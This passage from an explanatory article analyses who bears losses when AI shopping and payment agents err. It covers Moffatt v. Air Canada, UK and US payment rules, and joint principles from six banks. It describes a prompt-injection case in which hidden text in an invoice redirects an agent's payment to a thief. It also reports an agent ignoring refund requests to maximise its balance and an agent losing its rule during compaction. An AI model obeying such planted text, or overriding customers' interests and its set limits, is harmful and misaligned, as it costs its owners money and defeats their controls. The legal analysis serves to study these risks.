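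This test suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and the judges limited their reasoning to such programs. A language model may choose a price that nobody programmed. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind should count in such cases but left the question to judges. Suppose a wholesaler types $90 instead of $900, and the agent notes in its reasoning that this must be an error, then orders at once. The note proves that the error was obvious, but it is much less clear that the owner, who never read the note, knew about the error.

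The second case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is about a false statement. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline refused it.

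Air Canada denied liability for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

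A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the Air Canada case, and the chatbot had not made a contract or spent money. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Even so, the decision should worry an owner whose agent promises refunds that nobody has approved.

### Three disputes that look alike

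An owner who wants money back has to show what went wrong, and different failures need different evidence.

| Dispute | In the shop | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The owner allowed one order of coffee and the agent placed two | The instructions in force that day, and what the wholesaler knew of them |
| The agent followed its instructions but someone deceived it | It paid a genuine debt into a thief's account | The exact text the agent received, and the supplier's saved bank details |
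| The agent bought something allowed but unwanted | The owner wanted beans and got cans | The limits the owner approved, and what the agent showed the owner beforehand |

When an agent exceeds its instructions, the wholesaler will argue that it was entitled to trust the order. The owner usually has a weak defence if the wholesaler never saw the agent's limits, so there is good reason to send wholesalers a signed mandate stating them. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* points out that the company that supplied the agent may reply that the agent stayed within its settings. The owner then needs the original instructions as well as the payment record.

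Deception is harder to establish. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, three cases can look alike early in a dispute: an honest agent that misread its instructions, an agent under a criminal's control, and a criminal's agent posing as the customer's. A summary the agent writes afterwards won't show which one occurred, so the owner should keep the original messages.

The same article describes a customer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair that is within budget but that they would never have chosen. If nothing in the instructions ruled out the shoes, the customer will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the bank can seldom help because it may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

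### One deceived payment, under two sets of rules

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank dated 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent obeys, without the owner clicking on or approving anything. Suppose the invoice is for £700.

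The owner has two possible routes to a refund in the UK. The first is for unauthorised payments, which banks must refund promptly. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented to this payment by letting the agent settle invoices. The owner can reply that this permission covered only known suppliers at verified accounts, not an account given in an email. RUSI finds the rules unclear on this point. The owner's argument would be stronger if the agent had a written instruction to pay only saved accounts rather than a general order to pay the bills.

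The second route covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for this fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). However, the definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the rules don't address the deception of software. The bank could therefore argue that the first route doesn't apply because the payment was authorised, and that the second doesn't apply because no person was deceived.

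There is a good case for including such payments in the second. If the owner had been fooled by a forged invoice, the business could have claimed. It seems odd for the business to lose that protection because the thief fooled its software instead. The main objection is that banks would be insuring the judgement of models they neither chose nor built. Freshfields warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

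The push-payment scheme doesn't cover card payments. The same question of consent arises, but the owner can also ask the card issuer to reverse the charge, for example if the agent bought from a fake shop that never delivered.

American law depends more on who is paying. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out the main rules.

| Payment | Rule | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's electronic bank transfer | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Giving an agent the login details creates a presumption that its transfers are authorised, even if it exceeds its instructions. The consumer bears the loss |
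| Consumer's credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Apparent authority is enough to authorise the charge, but the consumer can dispute goods that never arrived. The merchant usually bears the loss |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer bears the loss |

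An American shop that sent $700 to the thief by bank transfer would probably lose it, while a similar British shop would have two arguments for a refund. If the American shop had used a business card, its chances of a refund would depend largely on the card network's rules and its agreement with the card issuer.

Experts disagree about how settled the question is. According to the Mondaq article, it is clear enough how losses are divided between customers and banks. According to a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), it is uncertain how American consumer protection rules apply to payments by agents. The two sources may be discussing different cases, since people have long shared passwords with helpers, but credentials that work only within signed limits are new.

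The law is least clear about claims against the company that provides the agent. Visa requires these providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. According to Mondaq, compliance probably protects a provider from network fines, but customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority it was given.

### What six banks proposed

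On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for purchases by agents. They complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of dispute processes that leave out some of the parties, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

The five principles are transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The fullest account, InfoCom's Greek-language *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), reports that the principles are voluntary and have no timetable. An agent should disclose that it is an agent, whom it acts for and how it chooses, including any sponsored options. The banks plan a further paper on putting the principles into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish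 agentic commerce principles*.

Two of the banks' requests would directly affect losses. The banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). They also want liability to reflect where risks and errors enter a transaction.

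Both would benefit customers, but they would also benefit the banks. If the error entered through a model or a merchant's website, the bank would have a reason not to pay for it. The principle of choice opposes making customers use particular digital wallets, and such wallets could displace banks. NatWest's *Agentic Payments* acknowledges that agents could change which institutions customers trust with payments. The banks also have competitors to catch up with. Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) describes financial technology and payment companies as already "forging ahead". Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports the banks' warning that agents may steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protections, which concerns the banks' rivals as well as their customers.

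The rule about where errors enter is sensible but doesn't settle the invoice case. The thief wrote the hidden text, the model obeyed it, the owner let the agent accept new bank details, and another bank gave the thief an account. Any of these could count as the point of entry. Britain splits the loss equally between the two payment firms, which is cruder, but the customer doesn't have to wait while the firms argue about which was more at fault.

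### Consumers, merchants and agent providers

Consumer groups hold that people should keep their existing rights when they use an agent. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* states that consumer protection laws already apply fully to AI, and adds nine principles for judging whether a financial product works in the consumer's interest. This claim is stronger than CBA's, but it leaves a practical problem because a law can apply fully and still treat the agent's payment as authorised.

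Merchants fear that customers will blame their agents and reverse charges for goods that the merchant delivered correctly. InfoCom lists merchants' concerns, including disputes that arise for reasons beyond their control. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, found that many were preparing for agents but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

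Agent providers have an interest in treating the agent as the customer's tool, which would make the customer responsible for any purchase within the agent's settings. UNCITRAL's rule on whose act a purchase is supports that position in a dispute with the seller, but not in a dispute with the provider's own customer.

Until legislators decide who bears these losses, contracts will settle much of the question. Freshfields suggests that payment firms agree with agent developers on how to share losses. For trade between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms drafted with UNCITRAL's collaboration, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Large companies can negotiate such terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept whatever its agent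 provider offers.

### How liability affects the agent's rules

Whoever pays for an agent's lapses has a reason to insist on limits that the agent can't break. With the invented figures used earlier, the $200 rule prevents an expected loss of $90 per order and costs $20 in good deals that the shop misses. If the owner bears a share *s* of any loss, keeping the rule pays the owner only when

s × $90 > $20

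or when *s* is above about 22%. If a bank refunds 80% of losses, the rule saves the owner only $18 and still costs $20, so the owner would drop it, although it saves the owner and the bank $70 between them. The bank, which would then lose $72 per order, could refuse refunds to customers who set no limits, or enforce a limit itself.

The owner can't retrain the model to resist hidden text. The provider can, but would have less reason to if the owner paid for every loss. However, the provider doesn't know which suppliers the shop trusts or how much the shop can afford to lose. A reasonable division would make the owner bear losses from bad purchases within the limits the owner chose, and make the provider bear losses when its software lets the agent exceed them. Both sides would then also have a reason to write the limits down precisely.

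Damages can't deter an agent in the way they deter a person or a company, because the agent owns nothing and the money in its account belongs to its owner. A court award would affect its conduct only if someone changed the model, its instructions or its limits. Fines taken from the account might influence an agent told to maximise its balance, such as Claude Opus 5 when it ignored refund requests. But a fine won't help if the agent has lost its rule during compaction, and the *ScamWorld* results suggest that it would do little if a thief has fooled the agent.

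Damages also fail when the owner can't pay them. Someone could run an agent through a company that holds $1,000 and let the agent sign the $10,800 coffee contract described earlier. If the company collapsed, the wholesaler could win in court and still collect almost nothing. Before accepting such an order, the wholesaler should find out which company the agent acts for and ask for a bond or for payment before each delivery.
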